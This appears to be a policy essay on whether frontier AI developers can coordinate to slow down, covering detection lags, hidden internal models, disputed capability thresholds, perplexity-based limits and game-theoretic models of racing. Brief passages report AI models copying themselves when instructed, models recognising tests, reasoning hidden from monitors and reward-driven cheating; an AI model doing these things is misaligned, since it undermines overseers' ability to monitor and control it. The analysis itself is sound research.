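The zones exist because willing firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice and follow. Faster detection makes it easier for one firm to stop first, since a willing rival follows sooner. But it can undermine an agreement to stop together, because a firm can keep racing until it has proof that its rival stopped, and it loses less by waiting for that proof when detection is faster.

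The table shows what each choice is worth to a firm, per unit of its current profit, if it thinks its rival is 8.3% likely to be willing to stop. The columns for stopping together and waiting for proof assume that a willing rival stops at the agreed time, while the column for stopping first assumes that it races until it notices the firm has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Both race forever |
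|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| **1** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| **0.5** | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Two willing firms can no longer agree to stop together once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile once it falls below about 0.56. With a delay of 4, stopping on time is worth more than waiting for proof, so the two firms can stop together. With a delay of 1, each firm would rather wait for proof, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so both firms race forever in every equilibrium. With a delay of 0.5, stopping first is worth slightly more than racing, so early stopping becomes possible again.

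Faster detection only partly solves the problem. At this level of trust and a delay of 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever is about 90%. Even instant detection lowers this limit only to about 30%. One firm can still lead and the other follow, but they may not agree on which should go first.

This is a weak argument for keeping detection slow. In the example, faster detection can prevent early stopping only if firms put the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. Firms that trust each other more than this always have some equilibrium in which they stop early. A modest increase in trust would therefore remove the problem, and a developer might create that trust by publicly promising to stop under stated conditions.

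Stopping together and stopping first also depend on different information. Firms need an agreed date or event to stop together, and the simultaneous loss of their inability arguments could serve as one. A firm that stops first needs no such event, but it does need its rival to notice quickly that it has stopped. A public milestone is therefore most useful when firms cannot observe each other's conduct well.

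*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent, so its model applies less well to AI developers, which can resume training. A developer that stopped first and saw no response could start again, so it would risk less than a firm in the model. But its rival would have to keep checking that it had not resumed. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume, threats to do so could keep them racing past the point where the model predicts they would stop, or could lead them to stop earlier.

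### The gap between internal and released models in 2026

Leading developers use models internally before they release them. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had disclosed an internal model stronger than Claude Mythos 5, its best public model at the time. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September that before the model Astra's general release, it was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that Astra raised productivity so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months.

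His account conflicts with an assumption behind the limit of 0.61. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a hidden model does nothing for its developer until deployment. If developers use hidden models to speed up their research, cheating becomes more attractive. Suppose a hidden model lets A develop at 1.5 times normal racing speed until B notices, after which both firms race at normal speed. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag falls from 0.61 to about 0.12. If a unit of time were a year, the lag would fall from seven months to six weeks.

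The factor of 1.5 is only illustrative, but developers already rely heavily on AI in their research. Liberty reports OpenAI's figure that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every human workday. This figure measures how much the agents worked, which may be quite different from how much they sped up progress.

A release also reveals a developer's conduct only after the fact. The published test results cover what the developer had finished by the time of the tests, and it may already be training the successor. Anthropic's disclosure of its internal model gave rivals earlier information about its standing. That could encourage a close rival to cut corners, by Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning. The disclosure would support pacing only if rivals could also tell how fast Anthropic was advancing.

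Developers might therefore be most likely to show restraint when they know in detail what their rivals are doing but only roughly where those rivals stand in the race. For example, an outside evaluator could confirm that a developer had paused its largest training runs without publishing how well its newest model performed. The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, because anyone who knows where a rival stood in January and in June can work out how fast it moved.

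Rivals may never learn of some models through a public release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on concerns inside both companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. If a developer keeps its most dangerous model to itself but uses it for research, the lag has no fixed end. The model may also be dangerous while it is hidden, for example if the developer loses control of it, a possibility the deployment-lag model omits. Withholding a model from the public is a form of restraint, but rivals cannot infer from it that the developer has slowed down.

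Two proposals from late 2026 would limit this internal use. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. This would slow developers but would not by itself let rivals see what they were doing. Patel would also require the developer to make the model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor.

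Patel's rule would limit how far a developer could advance in secret, though not how long it could keep a finished model to itself, because rivals would see each model before the developer used it to build the next one. The rule would work badly for models whose developers had lost their inability arguments, because a developer that thought its newest model too dangerous to release would have to release it anyway or build the successor without it.

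## Whether a capability milestone is clear enough to coordinate on

To coordinate on a milestone, developers have to agree on when they have reached it. In laboratory experiments, cooperation has broken down when people knew a danger was real but not where it began.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) had students play a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 set aside. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and made nonbinding pledges of how much they would each contribute.

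If everyone buys 15 chips, each student ends up with €32.50. A student who buys only 10 saves €5, but the group then misses the threshold of 150 and that student ends up with €22.25. Nobody gains by cheating alone, so this is a coordination problem. Everyone buying nothing is also an equilibrium, because no student can reach the threshold alone.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. The group does best by buying all 200, which leaves each student with €30. But a student who buys 10 chips instead of 20 saves €10, gives up 50 cents in shared returns and adds only a 10% chance of losing €15, so that student can expect €38. Every student has the same incentive to buy fewer, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

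The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss, even when they did not know how large it would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and the groups were almost sure to lose the money.

In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the uncertain range. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrower than a certain width, and almost never did when it was wider.

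The payoffs of the 2012 game show why there is a line. Suppose the range is *w* chips wide and the group is buying just enough to be safe. A student who withholds a single €1 chip adds a 1/*w* chance of losing €15 and gives up 5 cents. Buying the chip is worthwhile only if

15/*w* + 0.05 > 1

which means that *w* must be below about 16. A range of 145 to 155 can therefore sustain cooperation, and a range of 140 to 160 cannot. The students would have to know the threshold to within about 5% either way.

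AI developers are unlikely to know where serious danger begins that precisely. A developer deciding whether to train a slightly stronger model faces much the same choice as a student deciding whether to withhold one chip, since the gain is fairly certain and the step probably will not cause the disaster. But the 5% figure does not carry over, because it depends on the payoffs. If the loss were ten times as large, the tolerable range would be ten times as wide, so developers that feared a great enough catastrophe could cooperate with only a rough idea of where the danger began.

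Developers are also worse off than the students in one way, because a single developer can build a dangerous model however much its rivals hold back. Only the group's total mattered for the students, so a generous student could make up for a stingy one.

However, developers can choose their own line, well short of where they think the danger starts. Under a grim trigger, rivals start racing again once a developer crosses the line, so that developer suffers whether or not a disaster follows. The line can therefore be exact even if the point where the danger starts is unclear. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could also choose targets, but missing one brought no penalty of its own. For developers, the penalty depends on whether rivals can tell that someone has crossed the line.

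### One threshold in several wordings

As of December 2025, the developers had not settled on a common capability threshold even for biological weapons, the danger they had studied most. The table paraphrases four of the policies that METR compared. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each apply their own wording to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well.

| Developer | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
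|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated |
| **OpenAI ("High")** | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| **Google DeepMind** | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
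| **Microsoft ("High")** | People of medium skill, such as those with a science education | Develop and deliver a known threat | Not stated |

A model that helped a biology graduate grow a known pathogen, but not spread it, could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which depends partly on how many people would try to make a weapon, and no test of the model can measure that number. The companies also use the same label differently. Microsoft reserves its top level, "Critical", for models that make it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon, while OpenAI puts help for novices one level below its own "Critical".

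The definitions differ at least as much for hacking. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a model reached the "High" level if it could automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. Google DeepMind again referred to additional expected harm. Anthropic monitored its models' hacking ability but set no formal threshold.

For automated AI research, Anthropic asked in 2025 whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model reached OpenAI's "High" level if it was as useful to each of the company's researchers as a strong mid-career engineer working as their assistant. A model reached one of Google DeepMind's thresholds if it had already been used to speed up AI progress substantially. A company could pass OpenAI's threshold long before Anthropic's, because an assistant can be very useful without being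 able to replace anyone. A developer can confirm that it has passed Google DeepMind's threshold only after the acceleration has begun.

Developers also change how they define these milestones. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so a rival that had planned around the old definition would have had to start again.

### When a crossing happened

A single definition can give several dates. A developer's tests might stop ruling out a capability in January, its model might gain the capability in March, and the tests might not demonstrate it until June. A developer that takes precautions as soon as it "cannot rule out" the capability will announce a crossing in January, and one that waits for proof will announce it in June, even if their models are equally capable throughout.

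OpenAI has used the earlier kind of date. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that it treated a launch as "High" in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the models met its own definition. This caution is sensible, since harm could occur before there is proof. But it is a poor signal to rivals, who learn that OpenAI has become worried but not whether anything dangerous now exists.

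When tests saturate, the date a developer declares a milestone crossed can depend on whom it asks. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, and 11 said at first that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher within three months, while five said it could or probably could. Anthropic then questioned the five again, but not the 11. Checking surprising answers is reasonable, but checking only the answers that suggest the milestone has been crossed will tend to delay the declaration. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* agrees with Anthropic's decision to release the model under its existing safeguards, but argues that the process behind the decision is breaking down and could not be relied on for the next major model.

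A developer has commercial reasons to prefer a later date for the milestone, but one that wants others to stop alongside it may prefer an earlier date. The tests and definitions are loose enough that either developer can defend its choice without lying.

### The dispute over self-replication

Self-replication is a line that AI may have crossed without general agreement that it did. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing and proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

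That December, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a paper titled *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. They told two publicly downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to replicate themselves and gave them tools to run commands on a computer. Meta's model produced a separate running copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%.

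Whether this counts as replication depends on the definition. The models copied files already on the machine, as the researchers had told them to. METR describes autonomous replication as a much harder task, in which a model spreads across servers, manages its own deployment and earns the money to keep running. Neither model had to do any of that. So the Fudan researchers could be right that models can copy themselves even if their critics are also right that no model had shown it could survive on its own.

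*Smokey, This is not ’Nam* complains that the debate on LessWrong quickly turned to what counts as self-replication, when it should have been about which new constraints developers needed. The post says models are now far past the line, but its main evidence is Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated autonomy tests. That is weaker than evidence that the model can replicate in the wild.

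The novelist Karl von Wendt, whose earlier list of red lines the post criticises, replied that past failures were a reason to define the lines better. He wanted them to be rules for developers, such as limits on training compute or required tests, rather than thresholds triggered when a capability appears. Such rules avoid the argument over what a model "can" do, if developers can agree on what to measure.

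### Perplexity as a measurable line

OpenAI proposed such a measure on November 30, 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

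The suggested yardstick came from the company's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued eight days earlier that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

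exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and model A gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If model B gives each token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. Researchers usually report perplexity as its natural logarithm, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for A and 0.69 for B. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a loss that a developer must not go below.

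*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on its internal code. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newest models among fewer than 2.3.

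Perplexity has advantages as a focal point. It is a single number, and it doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. Developers can also measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. They could then learn that they had reached a limit before building the more dangerous finished system.

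But OpenAI left out much of what a focal point needs. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not give a number for the first limit or say who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. The education researcher Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, but developers still have nothing to coordinate on without a number.

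### Comparing one developer's score with another's

Perplexity scores from different developers are not directly comparable. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores depend on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a correction for the splitting. Suppose model A divides a text into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while model B divides the same text into 125 tokens and has a perplexity of 3. B has a lower perplexity per token but makes more predictions. A's total loss is 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, and B's is 125 × ln 3, or about 137.3. Spread over 100 tokens, B's total gives a perplexity of about 3.95, so the two models are almost equal.

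This correction works only if both models are tested on the same text. Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own private data, so Anthropic's published losses, which run from 0.313 down to 0.225, cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Developers would need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, probably held by a third party.

A lower perplexity does not always mean a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right and assigns a probability of 99.9% to every answer it gives, including the wrong one. The second gets eight right and always assigns 80%. The first model is more accurate, but its single confident mistake raises its perplexity to 2.0, against 1.65 for the second.

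Equal falls in loss also don't mean equal increases in danger. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares loss to human reaction time, which is somewhat related to intelligence, but not linearly. Developers could agree to pause each time loss falls by 0.02 and find that one step changed very little while the next brought an ability nobody had expected.

### Kaplan's reply

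Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own losses. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's reply by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

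| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities "but not an upper bound". This is a serious weakness for developers that have lost their inability arguments, because they no longer have an upper bound on their models' capabilities.

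Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer near a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. 机器之心 explains that the developer could worsen the loss without weakening the finished product by changing how training winds down, or by training the model partly on something other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. But to lower its score on a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

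Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe, because developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic ran automated audits of four recent models that went through reinforcement learning together, and those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Scores ranged from 3.19 for the weakest model to 2.67 for the strongest, where lower is better. Kaplan accepts that this result is preliminary, partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. This makes them harder to monitor, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for wanting the limit.

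Kaplan's argument is strongest against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a broad capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. On the published figures, Anthropic would also reach a limit on the capability index before OpenAI, since Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. The gap may not be real, because Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable conditions, but its preference for the index does not look obviously self-serving.

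Adding more measures to a milestone would describe the danger better but make the milestone harder to coordinate on, because each measure gives developers something else to dispute. Developers could limit this problem by agreeing to stop when a model reached a fixed value on any one of the measures.

A precise threshold can also be of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Laws in California and New York identify frontier models using a very clear threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. But Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

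### A rough line and an outside announcer

A rough threshold might be enough if everyone learned at the same moment that someone had crossed it. Suppose A and B have both sincerely promised to stop when their models cross a threshold, and each relies on its own tests. A's tests show a crossing, but A thinks there is only a 60% chance that B's tests do too. With the payoffs in the coordination table, A must be at least two-thirds sure that B will stop for stopping to be worthwhile, so A carries on. The two honest developers race because they might read the evidence differently. If an outside body announced that both had crossed, A would only have to worry about whether B would keep its promise.

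Schelling's mediator had a similar effect with a figure that had no special merit. An announcer could state the date on which it stopped accepting a developer's inability argument, without finding the exact point where danger begins or proving that a model was dangerous. Each company now uses "cannot rule out" in its own way, but the phrase would then express one body's judgement, based on one definition and one set of tests.

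Such a body would need to see models before release. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心. Evaluators inside both companies could compare models that the companies had not shown each other, but the power to report incidents is much smaller than the power to declare that a whole industry has reached its stopping point.

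An announcement would settle whether developers had crossed the line, but not whether the line was in the right place. A developer that thought the line far too cautious would still be tempted to train one more model, as Barrett and Dannenberg's students were tempted to withhold one more chip. Only a response from rivals would remove that temptation. If rivals did not respond, the line could do lasting damage. In the comments on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, its author argues that every red line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful.

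The announcer would face the same problem if it spoke too early, because developers that had paused for a danger that never appeared would be slower to believe the next warning. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since evenly matched firms that have gone too far past the safety line may no longer think stopping is worthwhile. A rough line announced promptly could therefore be more useful than an exact one announced months later, but only to developers that already prefer stopping together to racing.

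## Whether a developer that holds back first gains anything

A developer that cannot count on its rivals to stop has to decide whether to hold back without them. In the coordination table, a reward that raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to *R* would lower the confidence a developer needs in its rival from two-thirds to

(2 − *R*)/(3 − *R*)

which is one-half if *R* is 1 and one-third if *R* is 1.5. Even a modest reward could therefore help developers with a coordination problem, so it matters whether the pessimists are right that none is left once every developer has lost its inability argument.

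### What holding back can buy

A developer that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety research and still finish first. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a plan in which a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months this way. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes a similar plan with a lead of 1 to 12 months, but does not expect this to ensure a high degree of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of research on aligning AI with its developers' intentions, which is longer than most of these leads, could greatly reduce the risk.

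A developer that is level with its rivals has no lead to use up, but it can still gain time by falling behind. In November 2026, when Anthropic was at most slightly ahead of OpenAI, it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Safety research is just as useful to a level developer as to a leader, but a level developer that pauses to do it loses its place in the race.

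A leader can also delay the arrival of a dangerous capability by withholding its model. Anthropic held back its model Mythos for four months, according to *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026). But a delay may achieve little if a rival is close behind. Singh recounts in *Anthropic* that the company's founders had earlier kept the first Claude from the public because they feared starting a race, and that OpenAI started one anyway with ChatGPT. Anthropic still grew into a company worth $1.5 trillion, so letting a rival go first did not prevent it from succeeding commercially.

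Once every leading developer has a capability, none can delay its arrival. One of them might still delay the next capability by holding back, depending on how much luck is involved. Suppose three developers each need 12 months on average to reach it, and each one's chance of succeeding stays constant until it does. The first success then comes after 4 months on average, or after 6 if one developer withdraws. If luck plays no part, each developer takes exactly 12 months, so one withdrawing delays nothing.

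Holding back can also earn the trust of employees, customers, investors and regulators. Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few recruits did this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its latest delay, so investors did not seem to punish it for holding back.

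This reward could survive, and might even grow, if all developers lost their inability arguments at once, because a reputation for caution helps a company stand out when its products are no better than its rivals'. But the evidence for the reward is weak. Amodei has an interest in believing that caution is rewarded, and investors may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was strong enough to withstand one. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown.

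Anthropic also seems to have felt the pressure to keep up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reports that days after that call, the company was considering a new release to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that when he worked there, any decision that risked leaving Anthropic behind needed a very strong justification, partly because people who think their company is the most responsible have an altruistic reason to keep it in front.

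The remaining reward is influence over other developers. Amodei argues that rivals can adopt Anthropic's published safety methods and may feel pressure to match its practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company but concedes that it also works to some extent for others. Given this concession, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic could set an example from second or joint first place, and that its efforts to stay ahead also push rivals to build more capable AI.

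If Mowshowitz is right, a developer that is level with its rivals loses little influence by falling slightly behind. Its task may even become clearer, since *Ten people on the inside* suggests that when an irresponsible company leads, responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can import. Developers that hold back can therefore still gain trust and influence, so the claim that no reward survives is too strong. They do lose the chance to delay a capability that they all have, and they no longer have a lead to use up.

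### What a month's delay costs

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts illustrative numbers on the cost of holding back. In the main example, three equally advanced developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when they have one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one developer would wipe out the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B*.

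Arriving early makes a developer more likely to win the prize but does not guarantee that it will. A month's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. A developer that arrives a year before its two rivals therefore wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

Delay lets researchers learn more before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world for longer to the models already in use. Gan uses *V* for the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. A *V* of 1% means that the extra month lowers the hazard by 0.01.

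If all three developers delay by a month, they reduce the hazard by the full *V*. Each loses 0.25% of its expected value because profits come a month later, but nobody's odds of winning change. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would therefore require another month's delay whenever *V* exceeded 0.25%.

A developer that delays alone faces a different calculation:

1. It makes only its own third of the industry's work safer, so the total hazard falls by *V*/3.
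2. Its profits come later, which costs it 0.25%.
3. Its odds of winning the prize fall, which costs it another 2.5%.

It therefore gains from the delay only if *V*/3 exceeds 2.75%, which means that *V* must be at least about 8.3%. This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. For *N* developers, the general formula is

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The example uses *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5.

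*Nr* includes *N* because a developer bears only one *N*th of the danger its speed adds. With three developers, rivals bear two-thirds of the expected loss from one developer's haste. The other term is there because the developer keeps the whole improvement in its own odds, which comes at its rivals' expense. Both effects make restraint harder as the number of developers grows. If the prize stays at 3*B*, the hurdle rises from 5.0% with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

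With these numbers, racing developers use half their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06% and take 69 months, and the risk is about 6%. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, they would use 7.7% and take 30 months, and the risk would be 47%.

Gan stresses that these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Like the 75%, the 18 months comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The 8.3% hurdle therefore follows largely from an assumption about how hard developers race, and is not independent evidence of how strongly they compete. Without the prize, the hurdle would be only 0.75%, so if the danger were really this high, developers would race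 this fast only if something like a contest drove them to.

If the danger is much lower, developers may race even without a prize. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, near the top of the range that surveys of AI researchers suggest, slowing down from the usual racing speed would reduce the hazard by only 0.63% a month. That is less than 0.75%, so impatience and the harm that falls on rivals would be enough to keep them racing.

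The developers in the model all start level, but the same odds formula can be used to estimate the value of a lead. A developer that is level with its rivals loses 2.5% from a month's delay because its odds of winning fall. The loss is about 2.1% for a developer that expects to finish a year ahead and 1.3% for one that expects to finish two years ahead. In this example, a lead reduces the loss from restraint, but not by much unless the lead is very long.

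### What one developer's restraint achieves

In this model, the danger falls if one of the three developers holds back, but much less than it would under a common rule. The table shows what happens when one developer cuts its research and its rivals adjust theirs. The last two columns show the approximate change in each developer's expected payoff compared with an ordinary race, calculated from these results using the model's payoff formula.

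| Restrained developer's research | Rivals' research | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all adopt the restrained level | Restrained developer's payoff | Each rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50% (racing)** | 50% | 75% | 75% | No change | No change |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% | Down 1–2% | Up 40% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% | Down 4% | Up 60% |
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% | Down 21% | Up 115% |

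The developer that holds back most reduces the risk by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve at the same research level. It loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, mainly because its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Its rivals' expected payoffs more than double, because they are safer and more likely to win. On these numbers, holding back first produces a large benefit, but nearly all of it goes to the rivals.

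A developer that chooses milder restraint, cutting its research from 50% to 10%, loses only 1% or 2% of its expected payoff. It finishes only about ten months after its rivals, because in the model research has diminishing returns and computing power doubles every six months. The model leaves out reputation and revenue from customers, so a small gain in either could make this developer better off than if it had raced. The result depends on the race being extremely dangerous, but it suggests that developers may overestimate how much they would lose through partial restraint if they consider only racing or stopping.

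When one developer holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival now has a better chance of winning, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. But an extra month's head start may also raise its chance of winning by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. For small changes among evenly matched developers, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize divided by *B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller.

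With two developers, *N*(*N* − 2) is zero, so any prize makes the rival slow down. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 3*B*, and with four, only if it is worth more than 8*B*. The main example is exactly on the boundary, so rivals do not respond to a tiny cut in one developer's research, but they do slow down after a large one. A developer deciding whether to hold back first could not easily predict how its rivals would respond, because nobody knows how valuable the prize will be.

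### Publishing all findings

If developers immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, the contest in Gan's model would disappear. They would all advance together, so none could improve its odds by working faster. Each developer's research would speed up its rivals' systems as well as its own, so the developer would have to consider all the danger its research added. With both reasons to race gone, developers acting separately would choose the same slow pace they would under a common rule.

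Test results only show a developer where its rivals stand, whereas shared findings let it catch up. But the result holds only if every developer publishes all its findings immediately. A delay would give the discoverer a head start, and private research would restore the reason to race. The model also leaves out foreign developers, who would benefit from publication. Developers that fear helping people make biological weapons could increase that danger by publishing findings that make AI models more capable.

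Publishing only safety findings is less risky, but it lets developers race faster. Suppose a developer that holds back finds a way to make everyone's safety research 25% more productive. The risk in the model would fall from 75% to 63% if the racing developers kept their original speed. Instead, they raise their research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Safety requirements that don't limit speed, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, achieve less because developers respond in a similar way.

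### How people respond to a rival's choices

Gan's developers choose one level of research and keep to it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han instead studied people who could react to each other. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. Every round, each participant chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps.

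The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending at each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. Players also earned a few points each round, and earned more if they chose Unsafe. However, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 90% maximum had a 45% chance of a setback.

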